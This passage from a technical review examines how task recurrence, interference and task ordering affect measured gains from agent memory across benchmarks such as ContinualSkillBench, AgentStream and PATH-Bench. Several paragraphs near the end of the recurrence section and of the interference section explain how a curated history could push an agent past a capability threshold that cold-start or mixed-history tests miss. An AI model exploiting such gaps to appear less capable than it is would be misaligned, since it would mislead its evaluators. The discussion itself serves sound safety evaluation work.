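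The closest measurement of how often templates recur comes from a person's work before any agent took it over. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) searches for routines in a record of 51 active days on one professional's computer, the author's own. A routine is an unbroken sequence of 3 to 60 actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, that occurs at least three times and involves at least two different named targets, such as a button and a text field. The most frequent was a three-step loop for composing a message, which occurred 181 times. Iyamu's software can turn a routine into a script with slots for the values that change, such as the message text, so a repeated routine corresponds to a shared template.

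Routines covered 9.0 percent of all action steps. This figure is partly circular, because a sequence counts as a routine only if it recurs somewhere in the same data. Iyamu therefore also built a list of routines from only the first 40 days. Those routines covered 8.6 percent of action steps in that period and 7.7 percent in the last 11 days. The small drop suggests that this person's routines were fairly stable over those weeks, but data from one person's desktop can't show how much of other people's activity is routine.

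Without the rule about named targets, the share of steps that belonged to some recurring sequence rises from 7.7 to 83.1 percent, mostly because typing and scrolling look alike whatever their purpose. Iyamu chose the stricter rule in advance and argues that only the smaller figure describes work that someone could delegate. That seems right for scripts. But the rule misses a routine whenever the user adds a click partway through, and it doesn't count shared skills or hidden structure, so the 7.7 percent doesn't cover everything an agent could reuse.

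A share of steps also can't be converted into a share of tasks without more information. In a stream of 100 tasks with ten steps each, 77 of the 1,000 steps might fall inside routines. If whole tasks repeat, those steps fill about 8 tasks, a recurrence of 0.08 per task. If each routine is a three-step fragment of a longer task, they could be spread over 25 tasks, a recurrence of 0.25.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tasks share skills, using a stream of 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. A language model listed the core skills each task requires, such as extracting information from a table or calculating a percentage change, without seeing the task's position in the stream. A second model turned each skill's name and description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and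 two skills counted as the same if their vectors' cosine similarity was at least 0.85. By this rule, 69.5 percent of the tasks after the first required at least one core skill that an earlier task had required. On average, however, earlier tasks covered only 35.5 percent of a task's core skills.

The labels seem reliable. Two people checked them for 50 tasks and accepted, on average, 92.6 percent of the proposed skills but only 5.2 percent of the plausible wrong ones mixed in. Deciding which skills are the same is harder.

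| Rule for matching skills | Tasks reusing an earlier core skill | Average share of a task's core skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Identical names | 59.6% | 26.7% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 63.8% | 29.4% |
| Similarity of at least 0.85 | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 79.4% | 44.5% |

When Guan and colleagues used another language model to identify interchangeable skills, they found 876 pairs, compared with 249 using the vectors. Only 18 percent of the pairs found by either method were found by both. The vectors for reading JSON files and reading JSONL files, a related format with one record per line, were nearly identical, but the model classified them as largely different operations. Code that an agent has written for one format would probably be useful for the other, so the results depend heavily on what "reusable" means.

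These figures should not be ranked because they measure recurrence differently. The 7.7 percent for Iyamu's desktop is the share of steps within exact sequences, while the 69.5 percent for ContinualSkillBench is the share of tasks with any skill in common. By Iyamu's looser figure of 83.1 percent, the desktop looks more repetitive than the benchmark. Researchers also selected the benchmark's tasks for shared skills, while the desktop and the production platform contain whatever work came up.

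### Recurrence is an opportunity

A precedent helps only if the agent finds it, understands it and needs it. ContinualSkillBench provides a rough test of this because it reports both recurrence and gain for each field. Guan and colleagues ran three models through the streams twice, once keeping everything from earlier tasks and once resetting before each task. The average gains on tasks where both runs produced a valid answer were as follows.

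| Field | Tasks reusing an earlier core skill | Core skills covered | Average gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 63.6% | 23.2% | 14.9 |
| Law | 67.7% | 29.8% | 5.8 |
| Finance | 67.7% | 36.6% | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | 70.7% | 41.6% | 5.2 |
| Office | 77.8% | 46.2% | 5.4 |

Healthcare has the least recurrence and by far the largest gain. Five fields are too few to establish a trend, but the table does not support the idea that more shared skills lead to larger gains. Much of the healthcare gain came from questions with one short correct answer, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32 to 86 percent. It reached the same 86 percent when it could keep earlier conversations and feedback but could not write to a skill library. The feedback may have taught it how to present its answers, which no list of medical skills would include. If so, the useful recurrence was in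 the grading, and a deployment with different graders, or none, would not reproduce it.

### How Continual Learning Bench selects for recurrence

ContinualSkillBench started from about 30,000 existing tasks and kept those that fit together. Asawa and colleagues wrote new tasks around a shared hidden structure for their Continual Learning Bench, which has six streams. Each stream had to meet three criteria. Agents must start well below the maximum score because they lack knowledge that general training could not have given them. The tasks must share a structure that agents can discover but are not told about. Earlier tasks must produce observations, such as error messages or test failures, that are informative for later ones. Experts in each field then judged, among other things, whether a system with memory would do better than one without.

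Asawa and colleagues point out that these criteria rule out combining tasks from existing benchmarks, because those benchmarks were deliberately built from diverse, independent tasks. As with LifelongAgentBench, the average gain is therefore measured on tasks chosen because memory should help with them.

In the database stream, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews stored in ten tables, and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores the fraction of the query budget left unused, so one reached after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores zero. Asawa and colleagues made the database harder to interpret by abbreviating column names (the price column became "prc"), storing prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups, and adding misleading columns, including an outdated average rating. An agent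 that writes these facts down needs one query where one that doesn't needs two or three more.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a second price column with updated prices and keeps the old one. Another table replaces the attributes table for musical instruments, which loses some of its rows and gets a new name ending in "legacy". Instrument review dates move into separate year and month columns, and 30 percent of the old values disappear. Some of these changes produce an error message if the agent follows its old notes, but the old price column still returns plausible numbers. The migration also tests for outdated memory, although most of what the agent learned in the first half remains true.

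Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory system on this stream, and all of them scored higher with accumulated memory than without it. Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model gained the most, scoring 22.1 points out of 40 with memory and 8.2 without, a normalised gain of 0.44. The same agent's results on two other streams suggest that the gain depends strongly on how the recurrence came about.

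| Stream | What recurs | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts for an invented furniture retailer | The same forecast each year, with new data and fixed growth rates to discover | 0.65 |
| Database questions | A disguised database | 0.44 |
| Bug fixes in two real Python projects | The layout, tests and conventions of each project | 0.06 |

The bug fixes are the closest to the coding agent's work. Asawa and colleagues took 9 issues from one project and 10 from the other, and kept each set in the order the issues arose within a single year. Claude Code's gain on these issues was smaller than its statistical uncertainty, so it may have been zero. Other systems did better, with a normalised gain of up to about 0.27, but four of the twelve lost points. One possible reason is that the models may have seen the code in training, since both projects are public. A private repository like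 the one in the example would leave more to learn. Real issues may also have less in common than questions written for one disguised database.

The sales stream probably overstates the gain from memory for a different reason. Each year the agent receives last year's sales for one of three stores, and the simulated data warehouse has discarded all older records. An agent with memory can keep the old data, along with its forecasting code, while a stateless agent has to forecast from a single year at a single store. Most companies keep their sales records, so a stateless agent working for one could look up the earlier years, which would raise its score and reduce the gain.

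Memory did not always help, even in a benchmark designed to have high recurrence. In the poker stream, the agent plays 120 hands against three types of opponent, each with a fixed strategy, so in 117 of them it faces a type it has played before. Five of the twelve systems still won less with memory than without it.

Asawa and colleagues also divide the normalised gain into two parts. Stability is the gain from the first task after each change of conditions, such as the first question after the migration, when the agent has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain from all the other tasks. Some systems showed almost no stability, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that most of these systems' gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. The conclusion is plausible, but this way of dividing the gain is biased towards it. In the database stream, only two of the 40 questions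 count towards stability, and the agent has nothing to remember on the first of them. Even a system that carried everything it knew across the migration would therefore show little stability in this stream.

### Templates and ladders

Tasks recur in many benchmarks as a by-product of how builders write them. For example, WebArena's 812 website tasks come from 241 templates. A template might ask for the best-selling product in a given period and leave the period blank. If an agent works through all 812 tasks as one stream, 571 of them come after another task from the same template, whatever the order. Recurrence at the template level is therefore 0.70, although WebArena was not designed to test memory.

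A simple check is to run the stream again with one task per template. Any gain that remains must come from shared skills or knowledge of the websites, and is more likely to carry over to users who never phrase two requests the same way. Any gain that is lost may still occur in a deployment where people ask for the same report each month with a new date.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) creates recurrence by making later work depend on earlier work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 ladders, each with five assignments that one person in one job might receive. In one ladder, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the differences between the old version and the current one, including the bug fixes that affect the team's chip. It uses this list to explain a faulty counter, then adapts the fixes to the old design and checks their effect on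 security. Finally, it repeats its earlier tests on an even older version so that it can write notices for customers.

The ladders carry over five kinds of knowledge: how to use tools, data from earlier assignments, strategies that worked or failed, a user's preferences, and the rules of a profession. If each assignment counts as a task, the author deliberately gave four in five a precedent. Some real projects are structured this way, but many requests to a deployed agent are not. The median session in the production trace contained only two requests to the model.

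The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model, completed 47.7 percent of the assignments, and it completed all five assignments in 23.3 percent of the ladders. No gain can be calculated from these scores because there is no stateless run to subtract. The scores also depend heavily on the early assignments, since an agent that fails one cannot attempt the next, and every assignment it doesn't reach counts as a failure.

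*Continual Learning Exam* proposes a comparison in which the agent's memory is reset before each ladder. That would measure what the agent carries from one ladder to another, but the benchmark's deliberate links are between assignments within a ladder. Measuring their effect would require a reset before each assignment. This is possible because an evaluation can begin at any assignment, with the necessary files from earlier ones prepared by hand. Evaluators would still have to decide whether those files count as part of the agent's memory. A stateless agent given a correct list of bug fixes may even do better than an agent that has to rely on its own list.

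### Retries are not recurrence

*Continual Learning Exam* mainly compares a run in which agents could submit each assignment once with a run in which they could resubmit after failing. Before resubmitting, they received feedback on the type of requirement they had missed. The share of completed assignments was higher when agents could resubmit in 16 of 17 combinations of model and harness, with a median increase of 5.3 percentage points.

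This increase does not measure the gain from memory. Feedback arrives while the agent is still working on the same assignment, so a second attempt would raise the score of many agents that forget everything between assignments. The paper acknowledges that the comparison assesses feedback and the extra attempt together. Part of the increase may come from lessons the agent kept for later assignments, and part from the gates, since passing one assignment gives access to the next. The two runs can't separate these effects.

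Counting retries as recurrences inflates a log's measured recurrence. If an agent fails each of 100 unrelated tasks once and then tries each again, the log contains 200 attempts, half of which are retries. The measured recurrence is then 0.5, although no task recurred. To avoid this, an analyst can group all attempts at one outcome into a single task and count a new task only when somebody wants a new result. This is harder with automated work, because a job that starts again after five minutes may be the next scheduled run or a retry of the last one. To distinguish the two, the log has to record whether the previous run finished.

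### What recurrence does to the average gain

A simple model shows how strongly recurrence can affect a result. Let *h* be the share of tasks with a useful precedent, *a* the average gain on those tasks, and *b* the average gain on the rest. Then

average gain = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*.

Interference can make *b* negative. Suppose, for illustration, that memory raises the score by 20 points on a task with a useful precedent and lowers it by 2 points on any other task. The values of *h* below are also illustrative.

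| Recurrence *h* | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 2 | +18.9 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 2 | +13.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 × 20 − 0.92 × 2 | −0.2 |

The same memory thus helps the same agent a lot in one stream and slightly hurts it in another. Memory breaks even when *h* = −*b* / (*a* − *b*), which is 2/22, or about 0.09. If irrelevant notes lower performance by 5 points instead of 2, the break-even value rises to 0.20.

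Putting the earlier measurements of 69.5 or 7.7 percent into the formula would be a mistake, even though they are close to two of these values. In the formula, *h* counts only tasks with a useful precedent. A task can share a core skill with an earlier one and gain nothing from it, for instance because the model already has the skill. Iyamu's percentage counts steps rather than tasks, and only steps in exact routines.

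The agent also has to find the precedent. Iyamu's related formula for the cost of a task includes a separate factor *q*, the share of repeats that the agent matches to the right routine. If a missed precedent has the same effect as no precedent, *h* becomes *h* × *q* in the model above. With a recurrence of 0.70 and half of the precedents found, the average gain falls from 13.4 to 5.7 points. Iyamu's formula also includes the cost of writing a routine down, divided by the number of times the agent reuses it. If a note takes a minute to write and saves a minute per use, one use makes up for the time spent writing it, but many notes are never used.

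The model treats *a* as a constant, but it varies. An earlier example of the same job usually helps more than an earlier task that only shares a skill, and a tenth example may add little to the first nine. An evaluator can allow for this by using a separate share and a separate gain for each level of recurrence.

The formula is most useful for applying a benchmark result to a deployment. An evaluator would label each benchmark task by whether it has a useful precedent, measure the gain separately for each group, and weight the two gains by the deployment's recurrence. Suppose a benchmark with a recurrence of 0.95 reports a gain of 18.9 points, and the evaluator measures a gain of 20 points on tasks with a useful precedent and a loss of 2 points on the rest. If a company finds from its logs that 40 percent of its own tasks have a useful precedent, its expected gain is 0.40 × 20 − 0.60 × 2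 = 6.8 points, about a third of the published figure. Estimating *b* requires enough unrelated tasks, and a stream with a recurrence of 0.95 has only five per hundred.

To measure how often its own tasks recur, the company could label tasks without looking at their order, as Guan and colleagues did. It could also build its list of precedents from the first weeks of logs and test the list on later logs, as Iyamu did. It should report scheduled jobs separately, because a few of them can dominate the count. Finding hidden structure would take an extra step, such as asking the developers which facts about the repository a newcomer has to learn.

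### When the benchmark overstates and when it understates

A benchmark whose tasks recur often overstates the gain from learning when the deployed agent's tasks have fewer useful precedents. This is likely if a vendor quotes results from Continual Learning Bench for a general assistant whose users ask for something different every time. It can also happen when tasks recur equally often but precedents help more in the benchmark, as with the disguised column names and discarded sales records. At a company with a well-documented database, an agent would have less to learn from experience, since it can read the documentation on its first day.

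Built-in recurrence does not necessarily overstate how often tasks recur in deployment. An agent that answers one analyst's questions about one poorly documented database does work much like the database stream, and an agent that runs the same job every few minutes repeats tasks more often than most benchmarks do.

Streams of unrelated tasks have the opposite bias. If an evaluator joins independent tasks from an ordinary benchmark, *h* is close to zero and the measured gain is close to *b*, or −2 points in the example. The same agent could gain 13.4 points in a repository where 70 percent of the tasks have a useful precedent, so an evaluator who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that memory does nothing for the agent. A null result from such a stream is evidence that the agent had little to reuse, but it is almost no evidence of how well the agent would reuse a precedent.

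This second error is the dangerous one for an inability argument. The agent in the earlier example scored 40 from a cold start, against a threshold of 50. An average gain of −0.2 points would keep it below the threshold, but a gain of 13.4 points would bring it to 53.4. Capture-the-flag exercises can easily produce the lower figure because each one may use a different practice machine with a different weakness, so notes about one machine help little with the next.

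An attacker, by contrast, may spend weeks on a single company's network, so every attempt after the first shares hidden structure with earlier ones. Attackers can also choose their tasks so that the agent's experience accumulates. Evaluators should therefore base the recurrence rate on the red team's account of how an attack would proceed, not on ordinary use, and test the agent on a series of tasks against the same target.

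## Mixing kinds of task in one memory

An attacker may spend weeks on one target, but most agents do several kinds of work. The coding agent, for example, uses one memory for its queries, deployment scripts and release notes. A fact learned from one kind of work may help with another, as the note about the test suite does. But mixing kinds of work also fills the memory with notes that are irrelevant to the current task. Some cause interference, as when the agent applies a rule about one-line code comments to the release notes. Others only make the right note harder to find.

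Suppose the harness shows the model the four notes most similar to each request. Only one note is useful, and each of the others has a 0.5 percent chance of looking more similar to the request than the useful one does. With 100 other notes in memory, an average of 0.5 outrank the useful note, and the model almost always sees it. With 1,000, an average of five outrank it, and the model sees it only about a quarter of the time. Notes from a different kind of work usually resemble the request less, so each one added is less likely to push the useful note out of the top four than a note from the same kind of work.

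### Six benchmarks in three arrangements

To measure the net effect, *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks and arranged all 300 in three ways. In the isolated arrangement, the agent had a separate memory for each benchmark. In the sequential arrangement, it kept one memory and worked through one benchmark at a time, always in the same order. In the interleaved arrangement, it kept one memory and received all 300 tasks shuffled together. The agents never saw their scores, so they had to judge their own attempts. The study tested five memory methods with three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7), and ran every combination with three random orderings of the tasks.

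The choice of method can determine whether memory helps or hurts. With GPT-5.4 in the interleaved arrangement, A-Mem raised the average score from 45.8 to 50.4, while ACE lowered it to 42.4. A-Mem stores linked notes and retrieves those that seem relevant. ACE adds its lessons to a playbook that becomes part of the prompt. The table gives the percentage scores, with standard deviations across the three orderings.

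| Benchmark | Kind of task | No memory | A-Mem | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | code that operates several apps | 44.6 | 37.9 ± 4.8 | 32.9 ± 1.4 |
| BFCL | function calls over several turns | 66.0 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 58.7 ± 3.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | research in a fixed set of documents | 50.0 | 52.7 ± 4.2 | 44.7 ± 2.3 |
| HLE | expert-level academic questions | 2.0 | 8.7 ± 2.3 | 6.0 ± 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | issues in real software projects | 62.0 | 62.0 ± 3.5 | 63.3 ± 5.0 |
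| Tau2 | customer service for a telecoms company | 50.0 | 76.0 ± 21.6 | 48.7 ± 3.1 |
| Average | | 45.8 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

Nearly all of A-Mem's gain comes from Tau2, and its average gain on the other five benchmarks is only 0.4 points. A-Mem scored 82, 94 and 52 percent on Tau2 in the three orderings. Its overall averages were therefore 51.4, 53.9 and about 46.0, the last barely above the 45.8 scored without memory. ACE's loss is better established, because its averages of 43.4, 42.1 and 41.7 are all below the score without memory.

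Some of this spread is due to chance rather than task order. The sequential arrangement always begins with AppWorld, so on AppWorld's 50 tasks the agent has the same memory and task order as in the isolated arrangement. Even so, one such pair of runs with Gemini scored 36.0 and 43.0.

The scores without memory are also uncertain, because Yan and colleagues report only one per benchmark, with no measure of spread. Gemini scored 34 percent on BrowseComp-Plus without memory, and it scored higher with memory in all fifteen combinations of method and arrangement. This benchmark accounts for about three quarters of Gemini's average gain of 2.4 points. If the 34 percent was low by chance, all fifteen gains are overstated.

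Yan and colleagues conclude that a weak model cannot improve from experience because its memory fills with failed attempts. Their evidence is GPT-5.4, which had the lowest average score without memory and, averaged over the methods, did slightly worse with memory in all three arrangements. However, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini without memory on AppWorld, BFCL and BrowseComp-Plus. Its low average comes from HLE and Tau2, so it is doubtful that general weakness explains the losses. Yan and colleagues limit their ranking of the models to this experimental setup.

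### Why interleaving can beat blocks

Averaged over models and methods, memory added 1.37 points in the isolated arrangement, 0.90 in the interleaved one and 0.75 in the sequential one. Interleaving shuffles the tasks, so each may follow one of a completely different kind, but it doesn't increase the average amount of unrelated material in memory that could cause interference. Each task shares its stream with 250 tasks from other benchmarks, and on average half of them come before it, whether the stream is shuffled or sequential. Yan and colleagues also kept the order within each benchmark constant, so the tenth AppWorld task always follows the same nine AppWorld tasks.

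When tasks are grouped into blocks by benchmark, the amount of unrelated material before a task depends on the order of the blocks. The AppWorld tasks come first, so they have none before them, while every Tau2 task comes after all 250 tasks from the other five benchmarks. An agent that keeps revising its notes may also spend 50 tasks adapting them to one benchmark and then find that they don't suit the next. In a shuffled stream, it has to keep its notes useful for all six. Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that varied tasks help the agent form lessons that transfer.

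The evidence that interleaving is better than blocks is weak. The difference is just 0.15 points, and most of it comes from the unstable Tau2 scores. Interleaving had the higher average in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and method, but a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least 10 times about 15 percent of the time. Yan and colleagues also always ran the blocks in the same order, with Tau2 last.

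Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, found the opposite with their own memory method in ten environments. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent scored 44.1 on average when it learned from similar tasks in blocks and 39.6 when the tasks came in random order. Holding back new experiences until five from the same environment could enter the memory together raised the random-order score to 41.6. Their method sorts past attempts into clusters as they arrive and summarises each cluster as a skill, which is probably easier when similar attempts arrive together. They also tested the agent after it had learned from the whole stream, whereas Yan and colleagues scored each task as it came. The effect of order depends both on how the agent organises its memory and on when the evaluator tests it.

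### Why the best method changes with the arrangement

AgentStream provides stronger evidence that some methods suit mixed work better than others. The next table gives the average gain in points across the three models.

| Method | What it does | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | adds lessons to the prompt | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness evolution | revises the prompt, skills and notes | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
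| A-Mem | retrieves linked notes | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | retrieves strategies from successes and failures | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | retrieves reusable skills | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

In an isolated stream, most of ACE's playbook concerns the kind of task at hand, so including it in the prompt does little harm and saves the agent from searching for it. In the interleaved stream, the model also has to read lessons about five other kinds of task. The three methods that retrieve entries can leave out most of the irrelevant ones, and all three did best in the interleaved arrangement. A-Mem's advantage there is small and comes largely from Tau2, but ReasoningBank and AutoSkill each did better interleaved than isolated in seven of nine comparisons.

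The size of ACE's playbook may also matter. At the end of the interleaved stream, it had 209 entries with Gemini, 552 with GPT-5.4 and 1,251 with Claude. Gemini was the only model that scored higher with ACE than without memory. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with a long playbook distracting the model. A longer playbook also costs more to read. With GPT-5.4, an isolated task cost 1.7 times as much with ACE as without memory, and an interleaved task cost 3.0 times as much.

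A ranking of memory methods from single-domain streams may therefore not apply to a general assistant. Asawa and colleagues found that leaving earlier work in the prompt outperformed dedicated memory systems on Continual Learning Bench, where each stream covers one field. That advantage could disappear if the prompt also contained work from the other five fields. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 memory methods in *EvoMemBench* and found that no form of memory worked consistently in every setting. Stored procedures helped when they matched the structure of the new task, which happens less often in a mixed stream.

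### Helpful and harmful histories

Interference can also occur within one kind of work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, first estimated which tasks help with which others. They took 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and measured how well a model solved task *j* after seeing task *i* as a worked example:

transfer(*i* → *j*) = score on *j* with *i* as an example − score on *j* without an example.

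Three models ran each pair five times, and each model then voted on whether the example helped, harmed or made no difference. Yang and colleagues accepted a relation if at least two models agreed, which happened for 86 percent of the 14,280 ordered pairs. That is only 8 percentage points more than the 78 percent expected if the models had voted at random among the three options.

A further experiment gives better support for the labels. Yang and colleagues chose 50 tasks and gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash between 3 and 12 examples before each one. Examples labelled as helpful raised the average score by 8.8 to 13.7 points, depending on how many there were. Those labelled as harmful lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points. Random examples raised it by 0.1 to 3.9 points. The choice of examples changed the score by around 20 points or more, even though all the tasks involved programming.

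Yang and colleagues tested agents with memory by having them repeat one task, the probe, throughout the stream without storing anything from it. The agent attempts the probe with an empty memory, does five tasks that help with the probe as a warm-up, and tries it again. It then works through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe every 6 to 12 tasks. Of these 100 tasks, 70 percent are helpful to the probe in a favourable history, and 70 percent are harmful in an unfavourable one. The table shows how much three of the eight agents gained on the probe compared with their first attempt. The gains after the warm-up were calculated from the paper's figures for transfer and forgetting.

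| Agent | History | Gain after the warm-up | Average gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG, retrieves similar past attempts | favourable | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| | unfavourable | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2, also retrieves past attempts | favourable | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| | unfavourable | 17.2 | 7.0 |
| AutoSkill, retrieves reusable skills | favourable | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| | unfavourable | 7.2 | 6.7 |

The two agents that retrieve whole attempts lost much of their early gain in the unfavourable histories, but AutoSkill lost very little. The two types of history aren't directly comparable, because agents had a larger early gain to lose in the unfavourable ones. The warm-up consists of helpful tasks in both types, but it improved BGE-M3 RAG by 20 points in the unfavourable histories and 6 in the others, probably because the sequences used different probes.

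A smaller experiment avoids this problem by testing agents on the same probe after different sets of five tasks. Helpful sets improved all eight agents. After harmful sets, four agents still improved and four got worse, with BGE-M3 RAG falling by 14.7 points. When a helpful set followed a harmful one, seven of the eight agents recovered. Recent experience thus affected the score more than older experience did, so a test that stops just after a harmful set can make an agent look worse than it would a few tasks later.

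Averaging over a whole stream hides most of these effects. AutoSkill's average score exceeded the model's score without memory by 3.8 points in favourable histories and 3.3 points in unfavourable ones, because a task that harms the probe may help other tasks in the stream. The effect also depends on the kind of work. On WildToolBench, where each task is a conversation that requires several tools, probe scores stayed within about five points of the score after the warm-up, and three agents did at least as well with unfavourable histories as with favourable ones for most of the sequence.

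*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) criticises streams whose builders do not control how the tasks relate to each other. It reports that such streams barely distinguish between memory designs and often show limited gains or even losses, while controlled streams show differences in how well agents learn more clearly. A controlled stream is a better test of what a memory can do, but it predicts performance in deployment only if the tasks there are related in a similar way.

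### Memory for tasks and memory for people

An agent may need to remember facts about its users, such as whether a developer wants every change explained or only the code, as well as how to do the work. *AgentMemoryBench*, introduced in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, tests both kinds of memory together, whereas earlier benchmarks usually tested them separately. Its streams can interleave tool use, web tasks and simulated physical tasks with long conversations. Its five test modes cover improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting knowledge.

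The benchmark paper also proposes keeping task memory and personal memory in separate stores, with a small router that decides which store to read or update. This should reduce interference between the two, but the router can choose the wrong store. If a developer says "never run the tests on the production database", the router might file this as a personal preference and fail to retrieve it when a colleague asks the agent to run the tests. A benchmark that tests the two kinds of memory separately would miss both the interference and the router's errors.

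### When a single-domain stream misleads

A single-domain stream is likely to overstate the gain from learning when the deployed agent handles a mix of unrelated tasks and puts all its lessons in the prompt. In AgentStream, ACE gained 2.28 points with separate memories but lost 1.26 with a shared memory and interleaved tasks. A good filter can reduce this bias. Yang and colleagues had a model decide before each task whether to keep, shorten or discard the retrieved material. This reduced forgetting in all twelve conditions, although it lowered AutoSkill's average score on the programming tasks by 2 to 3 points.

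A single-domain stream may understate the gain from memory when different kinds of work share an environment. The coding agent's queries, scripts and bug fixes all concern one company's systems, so a note from any of them may help with the others. AgentStream is a poor model of this situation because its six benchmarks use different tools, cover different subjects and share almost no facts. It tests for interference but gives notes from one benchmark little chance to help with another, so its interleaved results may also understate the coding agent's gain.

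Interference can make an inability argument look stronger than it is. If evaluators fill an agent's memory with a general mix of work before testing it, irrelevant notes may hide what it could do with a better history. An attacker can start with an empty memory and give the agent only work that helps with the attack. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with a score of 40 and a threshold of 50, responded to its history as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did to examples. A random history would raise its score to at most 43.9, but a helpful one could raise it to 53.7. Evaluators should also test the agent with a memory built only from tasks that the red team expects to help.

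### Choosing the arrangement and the number of orderings

The isolated arrangement suits an agent that has a single purpose, such as answering an analyst's database queries, or that keeps a separate memory for each kind of work. The interleaved arrangement is closer to the deployment of a general assistant that switches subjects often, provided the kinds of task occur in the same proportions as in that deployment.

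An employee's agent usually gets its tasks in an order somewhere between blocks and a full shuffle. It may spend a morning on billing, move on to the website, and return to billing the next day. AgentStream's sequential arrangement visits each benchmark only once, so it can't test whether notes from one kind of task are still useful when that kind of work resumes. A better stream would have shorter blocks that recur.

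The company can estimate the length of these blocks from its logs by counting how often a task is followed by another of the same kind. In AgentStream's sequential arrangement, 294 of the 299 transitions are between tasks of the same kind, compared with about 49 in the interleaved one. If *r* is the share of such transitions, the average block has about 1 / (1 − *r*) tasks. A share of 0.7 would mean blocks of about three tasks, which is much closer to interleaving than to blocks of 50.

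One ordering is rarely enough, since the order alone can change which agent looks best. Yang and colleagues ran four agents on the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders, and the agent with the highest average in one order had the lowest in the other. How many orderings are needed depends on how much the scores vary. With *n* orderings and a standard deviation of *s*, the 95 percent confidence interval extends on either side of the average by

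margin = *t* × *s* / √*n*,

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and is 4.30 for three orderings.

For ACE with GPT-5.4 in the interleaved arrangement, *s* is 0.9 points and the margin is 2.2 points, so three orderings are enough to show that the loss of 3.4 points is probably real. For A-Mem, *s* is 4.0 and the margin is 10 points, more than twice the gain of 4.6. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 18 orderings, which would cost about $10,000 at the reported $1.89 per task. These margins leave out any error in the score without memory, so the true uncertainty is larger.

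A practical approach is to start with about five orderings, calculate the spread of the results, and add more orderings if the margin of error is too wide for the decision. The runs without memory need repeating as well. Repeating one ordering several times would show how much of the spread is due to chance. If the stream has blocks, their order should also vary. With six kinds of work, six block orders are enough for each kind to appear once in every position.

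## Longer streams and changing work

By its sixth week, the coding agent has a much larger memory than it had in its first. Its developers' requests and the repository have also changed. A short stream in a fixed environment doesn't capture these differences, although each can raise or lower the gain. An evaluator could test them separately as follows.

| Difference | In the repository | Test |
|---|---|---|
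| The memory grows | Ten notes become four hundred | Lengthen the stream, but keep the mix of tasks and the environment constant |
| Other tasks arrive | Developers finish the billing work and start on a mobile app | Change the mix of tasks, but keep the environment constant |
| The environment changes | Billing moves into a separate service | Move files or alter rules, but keep asking for the same kinds of result |

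In a deployment these happen together, so when an agent's gain falls late in a stream, it is hard to tell why.

### Three streams in chronological order

*Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns three existing benchmarks into long streams by putting their tasks in roughly the order they arose.

| Stream | Tasks | Period | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBench | 5,075 | 6 to 22 February 2026 | bets on prediction markets, using saved prices and news |
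| CTF-Dojo | 261 | 2011 to 2024 | solves capture-the-flag challenges |
| FutureX | 503 | January to April 2026 | forecasts events, with tools for searching |

Liu and colleagues compared eight ways of revising an agent's harness (its prompt, skills, tools and notes) between batches of tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 attempts each batch, usually 100 tasks on PolyBench and 20 on the other benchmarks. Opus 4.6 then reads the results and revises the harness for the next batch. The weights of both models stay fixed. The baseline is a static Sonnet that keeps its initial harness throughout. Everything the revisions carry over to later tasks counts as memory, so the gain from memory is the margin over static Sonnet.

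Their full system divides revision among agents that analyse failures, investigate causes, write changes and test them. On the security stream, CTF-Dojo, it solved 50.2 percent of the challenges, compared with 37.2 percent for static Sonnet. Each challenge runs in its own container, so the 13-point gain probably comes from shared skills, such as ways to attack a weak cipher, rather than facts about one target. Capture-the-flag exercises can therefore produce a sizeable gain even without a common target, and a cold-start test would not detect this gain.

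But the gain depends on the method. SkillOS, in which a model adds, edits and deletes skills, solved only 29.5 percent of the same challenges. Each method went through each stream just once, so the paper's confidence intervals don't show how much results would vary between runs.

### Gains that arrive late or disappear

Liu and colleagues split the security and market streams into four stages and calculated the gain in each. For two methods, the gain changed sign between stages.

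| Method and stream | Earlier stage | Final stage | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Evolve, security | −2.5 (first stage) | +23.0 | +8.0 |
| SkillOS, markets | +19.6 (second stage) | −20.7 | −0.8 |

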